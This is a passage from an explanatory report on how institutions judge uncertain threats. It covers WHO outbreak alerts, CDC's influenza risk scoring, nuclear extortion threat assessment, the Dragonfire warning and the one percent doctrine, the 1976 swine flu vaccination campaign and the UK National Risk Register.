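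WHO moved quickly once it had a diagnosis. It declared an international emergency on 16 May, according to its outbreak bulletin, and announced it publicly a day later. On 22 May it raised its risk rating for Congo to very high and rated the risk high for the region and low for the world, according to NUS Medicine's *WHO Updates Rapid Risk Assessment for Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* (2026). The hantavirus cluster also had a low global rating. An outbreak can therefore become an international emergency while the risk to most of the world remains low, because the declaration depends on the danger to other countries and the need for them to act together.

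### Missed outbreaks and false alarms

The best available figures on delays come from a review of 41 health events in five countries, which Kayiwa and colleagues cite for comparison. Of these events, 54% met the seven-day target for detection, 71% met the target for notification, and 49% met the target for response. These figures probably understate the problem because they leave out outbreaks that nobody detected. The largest Ebola epidemic on record also went unnoticed at first. Authorities declared it in West Africa in March 2014, and investigators later traced the first case to December 2013.

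WHO does not report how many of the signals it escalates turn out to be false alarms, or how many of the signals it dropped were real outbreaks. Without those two figures, outsiders cannot use base rates to calculate how much to trust an outbreak warning.

Uganda's testing gives a rough idea of how often suspected cases in individual patients are confirmed. By 8 July the country had tested more than 2,337 people for suspected haemorrhagic fevers and confirmed the Bundibugyo virus in 20, fewer than 1%. Health workers can tolerate that rate because a false alarm leads only to a laboratory test and perhaps a few days of isolation, whereas one missed patient in a crowded ward can infect many others.

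### Rating bird flu before it spreads between people

Agencies also rate viruses that have not yet started to spread among people. CDC had no formal tool for this in 1976, when a new swine flu led to a national vaccination campaign. It now uses the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) for influenza A viruses that circulate in animals but not in humans. The tool assesses the risk that a virus will gain the ability to spread from person to person in a sustained way ("emergence") and how much harm it would do if that happened ("public health impact").

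Experts score ten elements from 1 to 10:

- **The virus itself:** its genetic variation, its ability to bind to human cells, its spread between laboratory animals, and its response to antiviral drugs.
- **People's vulnerability:** existing immunity, the severity of the disease, and how closely the virus matches available vaccines.
- **Its spread so far:** its geographical range in animals, the animal species it infects, and the number of human infections.

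Each expert scores only the elements in their own field. According to CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)*, the agency then averages the scores for each element, multiplies each average by a fixed weight, and adds up the results separately for the two questions.

A simplified example with three elements and invented weights shows why the totals for emergence and impact can differ. Suppose a virus scores 3 for binding to human cells, 5 for spread between laboratory animals and 8 for severity. If the weights for emergence are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the total is 1.5 + 2.0 + 0.8, or 4.3. Severity matters more for impact, so the weights might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, giving a total of 0.3 + 1.0 + 5.6, or 6.9. A planner can see that this virus is less likely to start a pandemic than its severity alone might suggest, but that a pandemic would be severe.

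In 2024 the CDC gave an H5N1 bird flu virus from a Texas dairy worker a score of 5.79 for its potential to cause a future pandemic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC raises bird flu risk assessment*. That score falls in the "moderate" band, which runs from 4.0 to 7.9. CIDRAP's *CDC pandemic review of US H5N1 virus on par with earlier assessments* noted that the risk was similar to that of two other recent viruses from the same branch of the H5N1 family. In May 2025 the CDC also rated two newer strains, from California and Washington State, as moderate. The moderate band covers more than two-fifths of the scale, so the label is of little use for telling strains apart.

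The tool gives planners a consistent way to compare animal viruses, for example when they choose which ones to study or develop vaccines against. CDC (2024) stated that it does not predict pandemics or measure the immediate risk to the public, so a score of 5.79 does not mean a 58% chance of a pandemic. CDC rates current risk separately, which means the same virus can have a moderate pandemic risk and a low current risk. CDC's *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (February 2025) rated the current risk as low for the general population and moderate to high for people exposed to infected animals.

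The UK's Human Animal Infections and Risk Surveillance group, which brings together human and animal health agencies, instead uses decision trees, in which each answer determines the next question. It assesses many kinds of infection as well as influenza. The group uses one tree to estimate the probability that people in the UK will become infected, with questions such as whether the disease is already present, whether it has a route into the country and whether people would be exposed. It uses another to estimate the impact, with questions about spread between people, severity and treatment. Each tree leads to a rating from very low to high, and the group also records how good the evidence is.

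Readers of a completed tree can see which answer led to the rating, but they may not be able to tell from an IRAT total that experts disagreed, because their scores are averaged. However, one wrong answer near the top of a tree can put the whole assessment on the wrong branch, while one wrong score in IRAT usually changes the total only slightly. The same averaging can dilute a correct warning when only one expert has spotted a dangerous change.

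## Nuclear extortion letters and terrorism warnings

In the autumn of 1970, officials in Orlando, Florida, began assembling $1 million in cash after an anonymous writer threatened to blow up the city with a nuclear bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear weapons programme, first boasted about its security, then admitted that some nuclear material was missing. Police eventually matched the handwriting to a 14-year-old boy's, as Larson (2012) recounts in *Don't Mess with the NEST*.

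Officials who receive nuclear threats have to consider that someone may be trying to fool them, which astronomers and epidemiologists can usually rule out. Almost every nuclear threat since 1970 has been a hoax.

### How the weapons laboratories judge a threat

In May 1974 the FBI received a letter threatening to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the writer got $200,000. Two US nuclear security officials wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) that the scientists sent to look for the bomb landed at a different airport from their equipment and lacked basic tools. The threat was a hoax. That November the Atomic Energy Commission made its Nevada office responsible for such cases, and the office set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), since renamed the Nuclear Emergency Support Team. Most members work at the national weapons laboratories and leave their ordinary jobs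 only for exercises and emergencies.

Sending the team out for every letter would have wasted a lot of money. In 1978 Fred Jessen of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory founded a programme for credibility assessments, which are structured judgements of whether a threat could be real. Specialists, including weapons scientists and experts on behaviour and language, separately assess whether the writer seems determined enough to act, whether the threat is technically feasible and whether anyone could carry it out in practice. The physicist Cameron Reed explains in an article based on Larson's talk that two teams always cross-check the conclusions before the programme advises on sending people.

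One early case involved real nuclear material. In January 1979 the manager of a General Electric plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, received a demand for $100,000 from someone who claimed to have stolen uranium. The plant confirmed the loss. A specialist in the psychology of language and NEST's scientists worked in parallel on a profile of the writer, which helped the FBI narrow its list of suspects. The writer, an employee, then led investigators to about 66 kg of uranium in a nearby field. It was low-enriched fuel, unsuitable for a bomb without much further processing. He had threatened to send samples to newspapers and activists, not to cause an explosion.

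Published counts differ on how often threats led to a response. In the mid-1980s, the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit* reported that NEST had responded to 20 of more than 70 threats, and that all but one of those 20 were hoaxes. Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, counted about a dozen deployments among more than 100 threats and incidents. The Christian Science Monitor reported not many more than 30 credible cases out of a total in the low hundreds. Some of these counts may include responses that fell short of a full deployment. By 2012, there had been more than 350 threats since 1970.

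Assessors therefore took between a tenth and a third of threats seriously enough to respond. The government could respond to that many false alarms because the deployments were small. As of 1996, NEST could send up to 600 people to a single site, but its largest deployment had used 45.

Nobody can measure how well the assessors would do with a real threat, because none of these accounts includes a letter from someone who had a nuclear bomb. If none of 350 threats involved a bomb, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.85% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.9915³⁵⁰ is about 0.05. The true rate is probably much lower because bombs are so hard to get, but the count of letters alone doesn't show that.

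Extortionists do sometimes tell the truth about conventional bombs. In August 1980, one left a bomb containing almost half a ton of dynamite at a casino near Lake Tahoe and demanded $3 million. It exploded when technicians tried to disarm it, but the building had been evacuated and nobody was hurt.

### The Dragonfire report

In October 2001, a month after the 11 September attacks, US officials received intelligence from a source code-named Dragonfire that terrorists had obtained a 10-kiloton nuclear weapon from the Russian arsenal. According to some accounts, the weapon was already in New York, while others describe only a plan to smuggle it in. Time magazine, which broke the story in March 2002, wrote that such a bomb would kill about 100,000 people if it exploded in lower Manhattan.

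Few people knew of the warning. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told President Bush about it at the morning briefing on 11 October, according to *Time to Bury a Dangerous Legacy* (YaleGlobal Online, 2008) by Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar and former Pentagon official. The National Security Council's counterterrorism group and NEST also knew. Bush sent Vice President Dick Cheney out of Washington in case there was a second bomb there, and several hundred federal employees joined him at a secret site to keep the government running if the capital was destroyed.

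Officials did not tell New York's mayor, Rudolph Giuliani, or its police department about the tip. Time reported that senior FBI officials did not know either, and that the White House wanted to avoid a panic. *Tip on Nuclear Attack Risk was Kept from New Yorkers* quotes Bernard Kerik, who had been the city's police commissioner, calling the secrecy "appalling." A White House spokesman said the government would coordinate with local officials on any "credible and specific" threat.

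CIA officials defended the decision in CNN's *New York Angered Over Terrorist Intelligence Gap* (2002). They said that the first write-up had already described the source as not credible, that two or three other reports that week were more worrying, and that if they had told the mayor about this one, they would have had to tell him about many others. This is a reasonable argument for filtering reports, but city officials could have prepared for an attack in ways that federal agencies could not, and they had no chance to decide for themselves.

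NEST searched New York and found nothing. Time reported that investigators concluded after a few weeks that the information was false. The Bulletin article, which draws on declassified details, says the search continued on a smaller scale for almost four years as a joint operation with the FBI and never produced a worrying reading.

The stakes may explain why a search lasted four years even if nobody ever believed the source. Suppose officials put the chance of a bomb at 1%, and each full search had a 50% chance of finding one that was there. After one fruitless search the chance would be about 0.5%, and after three about 0.13%. If a bomb would kill 100,000 people, even a 0.13% chance means an expected loss of about 130 lives, enough to justify another cheap search. Officials looking for a hidden bomb had no measurement as decisive as those that cleared asteroid 2024 YR4, and without a stopping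 point fixed in advance they could always find a reason to continue.

### The daily threat matrix

Senior intelligence officials were receiving dozens of warnings a day, most of them false. Each morning the White House also got a "threat matrix", which listed every threat against the United States from the previous 24 hours and could run to dozens of pages, according to HuffPost's *A Review of Jack Goldsmith's The Terror Presidency*.

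Jack Goldsmith headed the Justice Department office that ruled on the legality of counterterrorism plans in 2003 and 2004. In *Preserving the Rule of Law in the Fight Against Terrorism*, Goldsmith (2007) told the Senate that such reports encouraged an aggressive attitude in which officials often assumed the worst. He quoted Tenet, who wrote that nobody could read what crossed his desk each day without being "scared to death". One reason was that the reports seldom showed who would attack, where or when, so a reader could do little about any single threat.

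The World Health Organization's analysts discard almost all raw signals before operational staff see them, but the matrix gave the country's most senior officials a largely unfiltered list. It also listed only new threats, so its readers could not work out a base rate.

Fear of blame made the effect stronger. On 12 September 2001, Bush told his attorney general, "Don't ever let this happen again." When Goldsmith was considering a ruling that the White House opposed, David Addington, Cheney's lawyer, told him that if he issued it, the blood of the 100,000 people killed in the next attack would be on his hands. Addington gave no probability that the ruling would lead to such an attack, so Goldsmith could weigh the 100,000 deaths only against the law.

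Goldsmith nevertheless thought the anxiety was justified and would outlast the Bush administration. He believed any responsible president who knew of the threats would often have to assume the worst. Tenet's description supports his account, but it is an insider's testimony and doesn't measure how the matrix changed decisions.

### Signals, noise and unavoidable failures

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained why a true warning is hard to recognise in such a list. She distinguished signals, the evidence that points to a particular enemy action, from noise, the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around them. Before the Japanese attack in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and officials had many signs that war was close. Other evidence pointed to an attack in Asia or to sabotage. The army in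 Hawaii parked its aircraft close together to guard them against saboteurs, which made them easier to bomb. The signals looked obvious after the attack because people then knew which evidence had mattered.

Agencies that respond to a failure by collecting more reports will therefore gather more noise along with any extra signals. Ranking threats helps only if it accounts for likelihood as well as damage. In the 1990s Allison prepared a secret Pentagon memorandum, "A Hundred Horribles", which ranked possible terrorist attacks by the damage they could do. Allison recalls in *Preventable Nightmare* that a nuclear explosion in a US city came first and that a hijacked aircraft hitting a famous building was in the lower half.

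Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that some intelligence failures are inevitable. He traced the major ones mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, rather than to analysts who miss relevant data. The usual remedies either take too much of leaders' time or create new problems. For example, an agency can appoint a devil's advocate, but leaders may stop listening to someone whose job is always to disagree.

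A correct warning can look like a mistake if the enemy calls off the attack because it has lost the advantage of surprise, and people may then trust the next warning less. A CIA review of Betts's later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, endorses his view that a "zero defects" standard is unrealistic. If he is right, governments need plans for attacks they fail to foresee. But an agency can use his argument to excuse an avoidable error, since outsiders can rarely tell which failures were inevitable.

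### The one percent doctrine

Betts listed worst-case analysis among the remedies he considered flawed. Cheney adopted an extreme form of it in late 2001, when CIA officials briefed him on Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader. According to Jeremy Waldron's *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books, a Libyan informant had told the CIA that the scientists' organisation had also approached Libya about helping it build nuclear weapons.

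The journalist Ron Suskind reported Cheney's answer in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006): if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our ...". Cheney added that the issue was the response, not the analysis or the weight of evidence. The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* describes the result as a separation of analysis from action that guided US policy for years.

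A government can follow this rule for one threat but not for a long list. Suppose that fourteen items in one morning's threat matrix each carry a 1% chance of a nuclear bomb in a different city. Thirteen deployments as large as NEST's biggest before 1996 would occupy nearly all of the 600 people it then had, leaving almost no one for the fourteenth city. Yet there would be an 87% chance that none of the cities contained a bomb. The rule also gives officials no way to choose among the cities, because it requires the same response to a 1% chance as to a 60% chance.

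The doctrine also ignores the harm done by acting. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives. A search that harms nobody is clearly worthwhile, but a war that kills 20,000 people is not, even if it is sure to remove the threat. An official who treats the 1% as a certainty would compare the 20,000 deaths with 100,000 and approve the war.

Acting on a false warning can be dangerous. In 2003 the CIA gave the White House a list of flights that al-Qaeda supposedly planned to hijack, and Air France cancelled several transatlantic flights over Christmas. The information came from a con man, as Daub (2014) recounts in *How a Reno casino con man duped the CIA*. The cancellations did little lasting damage, but Cheney's rule would have supported much more drastic action on the same evidence.

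The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took the objection further. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, he argued that banning every action with a 1% chance of significant harm would cause paralysis, because so many actions carry that much risk. According to City Journal's summary of his argument, a long war meant to prevent another 11 September might create more terrorists. If that chance is at least 1%, officials following the doctrine must treat it as a certainty too, which gives them equally strong reasons to fight and not to fight.

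The administration did not apply the rule to every threat. It prepared for a smallpox attack with vaccinations and large biodefence budgets, but Bertram (2008) pointed out in *The one per cent doctrine* that climate change received no such treatment.

The doctrine has had partial defenders. In *Applying the "One Percent Doctrine" in a Vacuum*, the blogger Anonymous Liberal (2006) found nothing particularly crazy in the doctrine by itself but objected to applying it without regard to anything else. The danger that prompted it was real. The blog Now Without Hesitation (2010) noted that Suskind's book describes al-Qaeda's work on anthrax and its interest in nuclear weapons. Evidence about a secret group may never become conclusive before it attacks, so an official who waits for proof may act too late. Allison wrote of Dragonfire that the government had "no grounds in science or logic" to dismiss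 the possibility.

These are good reasons to investigate a 1% threat. The International Asteroid Warning Network also acts at 1%, but it only issues a warning, whereas Cheney wanted a full response at that probability. Supporters of his approach often argued that emergencies call for flexibility rather than rules. Stephen Holmes replied in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) that emergency manuals are full of rules written in advance, such as the instruction to airline passengers to put on their own oxygen masks before helping their children.

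### Whether the spending was worth it

In the decade after 2001, the United States spent over $1 trillion more on domestic homeland security than it would have if spending had stayed at earlier levels. In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) applied to this spending the cost-benefit methods governments already used for other hazards. In the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011), they accuse officials of neglecting probability by focusing on worst cases, adding probabilities that they should have multiplied, and exaggerating what terrorists could do.

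Adding probabilities instead of multiplying them can greatly inflate a risk estimate. If a plot needs three independent steps, each with a 10% chance of success, its chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Adding them gives 30%.

The low number of attacks after 2001 does not show whether the money was well spent, since the spending might have prevented some. Stewart and Mueller instead asked how many attacks the spending would have had to prevent to pay for itself. They found that it was worthwhile only if an attack on the scale of 11 September would otherwise have happened more than once a year. A simplified version of the calculation divides the yearly cost by the loss from one attack. At an average of $100 billion a year, the spending would break even if it prevented one attack a year that would have cost $100 billion.

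*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, another version of their analysis, also counts as an indirect cost 2,300 lives lost by the end of 2003 because of fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening, presumably among people who drove instead. Britain arguably faced a greater internal threat than the United States but spent proportionately much less than half as much on homeland security, according to a passage by the two scholars in Conversable Economist's *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (2014).

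One objection is that nobody can measure the risk of terrorism well enough for such a calculation. Mueller and Stewart answered that regulators routinely measure risk in nuclear safety and aviation, and that decades of data show how often terrorists attack and how much damage they do. Their answer works for bombings and hijackings, but there has been no nuclear terrorist attack, so there is no record from which to estimate how often one might happen.

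Estimates of that risk can reverse the result. Matthew Bunn, a colleague of Allison's at Harvard, used a model that gave a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism over ten years, or about 3.4% a year. Anyone who accepts that figure and assumes 100,000 deaths per attack can argue that the country faced an expected toll of 3,400 deaths a year, more than the roughly 3,000 on 11 September. If the probability is ten times lower, the toll drops to 340. The spending would also have to prevent nuclear attacks in particular, and much of it went on measures such as passenger screening that would do little to stop one.

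Some of the higher estimates now look too high. Allison thought that a nuclear terrorist attack on a major city was more likely than not by 2014 if governments did not change course. The physicist Richard Garwin told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such explosion in the nineteen years since was only about 1%. Better protection of nuclear material may have lowered the risk, a possibility Allison's forecast allowed for. Bunn's estimate is harder to dismiss because it implied a 71% chance of no attack in a decade.

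Other critics thought Mueller had not gone far enough. Veronique de Rugy agreed with his earlier argument that the country was overestimating the threat and spending too much. In *Spending too Much the Wrong Way on the Wrong Things* (Cato Unbound, 2006), she added that bad security is often worse than none, because people give up money and freedom for little protection.

Goldsmith's account of blame offers a different explanation for the spending. Officials get little credit for cutting a useless programme, but may lose their careers if they cut any programme before an attack. In a CNN commentary, Mueller and Stewart rejected this as an excuse, arguing that people may be irrational with their own money, but officials who are irrational with public money meant for safety are neglecting their duty.

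## The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American against a new strain of influenza that laboratories had found only in soldiers at one army base. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the campaign in December, and no epidemic occurred.

Officials had no reason to doubt the laboratory result, but they had to guess what the virus would do next. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs their decision. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, had asked Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Fineberg, a physician, for lessons he could use.

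### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976, Fort Dix in New Jersey held about 19,000 people, roughly a third of them recruits (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, 2006). Many fell ill that month, and one soldier who had refused to go to hospital died after an overnight hike. On 12 February, CDC identified swine flu in four men, including the dead soldier. Investigators eventually confirmed 13 cases. Blood tests suggested that many more men had caught the virus, most without serious illness. Richard Krause, then head of the federal institute for infectious disease research, put the number at about 200 in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, while Neustadt and Fineberg put it at up to 500.

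The virus had clearly spread between people, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. It was related to the 1918 virus, which had killed about half a million Americans. Many specialists believed that pandemics came roughly once a decade. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher, had just warned in the New York Times that they came every eleven years and that another was due soon.

The historical record only weakly supported the idea that pandemics come in a regular cycle. One review found ten definite pandemics in 250 years, at intervals of 10 to 49 years that averaged 24. That is a base rate of about 4% a year, or 8% if the review's ten possible pandemics are included. The search for further cases was also reassuring. By March, investigators had found no human-to-human spread outside Fort Dix, where another strain, A/Victoria, had become dominant.

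### How the probability disappeared

CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though Kilbourne thought one very likely. They did not argue over these figures at the meeting, because they regarded them as personal judgements rather than scientific facts, but later shared them with Neustadt and Fineberg. After the meeting, David Sencer, CDC's director, wrote a nine-page memorandum for the White House that contained no probabilities.

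| Date in 1976 | Who described the risk | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most committee members, privately | 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 March | Sencer, in his memorandum | "Strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | A senior health official, to Health Secretary David Mathews | Probability "unknown" |
| 15 March | Mathews, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
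| 19 July | Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, to Ford | Still possible, probability still unknown |

Mathews had combined two separate risks: that the virus would spread and that it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. Few committee members expected a severe disease. If each risk had a 2% chance, the chance of both would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. Even at 20% each, it would be 4%. CDC's current scoring tool for animal influenza scores the two risks separately.

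Sencer offered four options, ranging from doing nothing to a national campaign by public agencies and private doctors. He recommended the national campaign, which would cost $134 million. He argued against doing nothing on the grounds that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". His argument weighed money against lives but left out possible harm from the vaccine and the work health departments would have to put aside.

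Mathews thought the word "unknown" settled the matter because it meant a probability above zero. He believed no politician could tell voters after an epidemic that a 2% or 5% chance had seemed too small to act on. Budget officials were suspicious, but they challenged the cost estimates rather than the science. One of Ford's advisers saw the memorandum as "a gun to our head" because it would leak if the president refused.

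Ford wanted to hear from scientists himself, so on 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the two polio vaccines. Russell Alexander, the committee member who had argued most clearly for waiting, was not invited. Ford asked for a show of hands in favour of the campaign, and every hand went up. He then waited in the Oval Office in case anyone wanted to raise doubts privately, before announcing the campaign with Salk and Sabin beside him. Several of the scientists had thought the meeting was staged and the decision already made. One later regretted not telling Ford to hold off on vaccination until the threat was certain.

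### The liability law and the campaign

Vaccine makers expected lawsuits. In 1974 a court had upheld an award of $200,000 to the family of a baby who caught polio after vaccination, because the manufacturer had not given an adequate warning. With 200 million doses planned, insurers feared the cost of defending even baseless claims, and in June they refused to cover the manufacturers. The companies kept making vaccine but would not bottle it. Congress had little enthusiasm for a bill to indemnify them.

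A false alarm ended the deadlock. In early August an unknown respiratory disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania, and for four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. CDC ruled it out on 5 August, but the scare had built enough support for the legislation to pass. Under the law Ford signed on 12 August, people who said the vaccine had harmed them had to file claims against the federal government, which could then try to recover money from a negligent manufacturer.

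Vaccination began on 1 October, almost entirely among adults, because trials had shown that a single dose worked poorly in children. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died soon after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Nine states suspended their programmes. The CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day. If a million people of that age were vaccinated, 100 to 120 would die within a day by coincidence. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have warned states and reporters to expect such deaths.

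The campaign recovered and gave 6.4 million vaccinations in its busiest week. But in late November, doctors in Minnesota and Alabama reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. Early data suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common in vaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. Cooper suspended the campaign on 16 December. The civilian programme had vaccinated more than 40 million people, and Kilbourne later put the total at 43 million.

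By January 1977, CDC estimated that vaccination raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome elevenfold, to about 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death. At those rates, 40 million vaccinated people would have about 380 cases, roughly 350 more than normal, and about 20 deaths. A rise this small would have mattered little in a severe pandemic, but CDC had found only one possible case of swine flu without a direct link to pigs in autumn 1976.

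### The option to stockpile and wait

At the March meeting, Alexander asked what evidence would justify stockpiling the vaccine instead of using it. The committee never answered. He wanted the government to make the vaccine and prepare to give it, but to begin vaccinating only after another swine flu outbreak. In a letter to Sencer in April, he suggested waiting until September for evidence from the United States or the Southern Hemisphere. A first wave would also show which age groups were most at risk. Sabin, who had supported the campaign in March, came to favour a similar plan in June and proposed training volunteers to vaccinate whole neighbourhoods within a day or two.

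Sencer and his staff replied that air travel would spread the virus too quickly. They expected a pandemic strain to become widespread in less than two months, while vaccination would take two to three months and immunity another two weeks to develop. They also worried about being blamed. One official warned Sencer that if people died, the public would hear that the government had made the vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator".

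The cost of waiting depended mainly on how fast health workers could vaccinate people. The table assumes that bottled vaccine is ready when the second outbreak appears, that vaccination proceeds at an even pace and that immunity takes two weeks:

| Time needed to vaccinate everyone willing | Protected after 4 weeks | Protected after 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A few days, as Sabin proposed | Nearly all | Nearly all |
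| 6 weeks, as one state health commissioner claimed | 33% | 100% |
| 10 weeks, within CDC's range | 20% | 60% |

The campaign vaccinated less than a fifth of the population in eleven weeks, which suggests that CDC was right to doubt the faster schedules. But there was no epidemic to make people hurry, and Neustadt and Fineberg found weak assumptions in CDC's staff study, such as that clinics would close on Sundays during an emergency.

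By a rough calculation, waiting would have been the better choice only if the chance of a pandemic was below about 0.8%. Suppose a pandemic would kill 60,000 Americans, about as many as in 1957, and early vaccination would prevent half of those deaths. Waiting, on CDC's slower schedule, might lose 40% of that benefit, or 12,000 lives. The expected loss from waiting is then 240 lives at a 2% chance of a pandemic and 2,400 at 20%. Immediately vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 100 deaths at the rate CDC later measured, which equals the expected loss from waiting when the chance of a pandemic is about 0.8%.

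This supports Sencer's position in March, even at the low end of the committee's range, although it leaves out non-fatal paralysis and financial costs. It also shows why the lack of a stated probability mattered. Most specialists thought a pandemic became less likely with each week that the virus did not reappear. But the probability had been described only as "unknown", so there was no estimate to lower. When Ford asked in July whether anything had changed, Cooper could truthfully say no, and Ford continued the campaign.

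### Neustadt and Fineberg's lessons

Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that Sencer had combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers grow the vaccine in eggs, and they needed an order within about two weeks to secure enough of them. Mass vaccination could have waited for a trigger everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Neustadt and Fineberg considered it a mistake to take all-out action without clear evidence of danger.

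Neustadt and Fineberg's main remedy was to write down the assumptions behind a decision so that officials could check them later. In 1976 these included the assumptions that one dose per person would be enough, that no liability law would be needed and that the country could be vaccinated in three months, all of which proved wrong. They also wanted experts to give probabilities, because two people who give different figures have to explain their reasoning. Many doctors disliked giving probabilities, especially in front of laymen, so Neustadt and Fineberg offered Alexander's question as a substitute: which evidence would make us change course, and to what?

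They also recommended that scientists from other fields examine the influenza specialists' logic, because the specialists shared theories built on two or three pandemics and several saw the campaign as a chance to promote preventive medicine. They advised having people who had run local programmes look for practical obstacles before the decision. Before June, nobody at the health department had spoken directly to the insurers who would hold up the campaign.

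### The defence of the decision

Ford told Neustadt and Fineberg that he believed in gambling "on the side of caution". Thirty years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination as a position based on the science available in an unprecedented situation. A retrospective history, *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, lends this some support, since a month after the outbreak there was no evidence either way on whether a pandemic would occur, and nobody had met a situation like it before. The same history attributes the comparison with 1918 to the news media rather than the advisory committee, although Sencer's own memorandum had drawn attention to the link.

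The defence is persuasive for ordering the vaccine in March, a step that Alexander also supported. It is weaker for starting mass vaccination in October, after more than seven months without another outbreak. Other governments had responded more cautiously to the same evidence. Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and keep a small stockpile, while Canada's health ministry recommended vaccinating about half the population. Sencer pointed out that officials had reviewed the campaign in June, July and December. But in the first two reviews they had no agreed test for stopping it.

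### Effects on trust and later decisions

Califano acted differently in February 1977, when he had to decide whether to release a vaccine against A/Victoria flu. The strain had broken out in a Miami nursing home at the end of January, and the only vaccine against it was combined with swine flu vaccine. He consulted a broader group of experts at a public, televised meeting, then released the combined vaccine for high-risk people only. A year later, facing a new strain from Russia, he proposed federal money for states to vaccinate high-risk groups. This was close to the "minimum response" that Sencer had listed and rejected. Some senators scoffed at a plan "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

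The effect on the wider public is harder to establish. In August 1976, before vaccination began, a Gallup poll found that 53% of Americans intended to take part, and later polls showed a decline after the Pittsburgh deaths. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes lasting damage to public confidence and people's willingness to seek vaccines, but only as background to a modelling study. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small, but admitted that nobody had good data. Sencer lost his job as CDC director, and Neustadt and Fineberg were more confident that the agency had lost credibility with journalists, doctors and politicians, which could make its next warning easier to dismiss.

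Officials still had the episode in mind when another swine flu virus appeared in 2009. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) compared the president's position with Ford's, since both risked either neglecting public health or giving people an unneeded and possibly harmful treatment. *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) argues that the government paid careful attention to Neustadt and Fineberg's lessons, but that its messages about the new vaccine still did not match the public's beliefs about its safety.

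## The UK register that scores every national risk

In Britain, the department responsible for a major national risk now has to estimate its probability as a percentage, whereas the memorandum that reached President Ford in March 1976 gave no probability of a swine flu pandemic. The departments' estimates go into the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified comparison of the most serious risks to the country. Officials publish a version of it called the National Risk Register (NRR). The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July.

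The 2026 National Risk Register contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The linked scenarios are probably variants of listed risks, such as the separate scores for river, coastal and surface water flooding, because the register's chart has exactly eight such extra entries. The total of 95 is up from 89 in the government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), after seven additions and one removal. Defence Online (2026) reported that the government removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies because Britain had become less dependent on them.

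### How a risk gets its score

Every risk has an owner, usually the department that handles the subject day to day. The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. In the river flooding scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks and goes without electricity and telecommunications for several more.

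To be included, a risk had to have a probability of at least about 1 in 100,000 a year, according to an internal method paper from before Covid-19 that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published. (The paper also gives the threshold as 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million, presumably by mistake.) For attacks, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability and that the country was vulnerable. They put weaker candidates "under review", for example when there was too little evidence to assess them or when a more likely risk would have similar effects.

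The owner then estimates the scenario's likelihood and impact, and officials convert each estimate into a score from 1 to 5. Panels of experts from industry, universities, charities and government challenge the results, looking for missing information and inconsistent scores, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) states that each panel has an independent chair.

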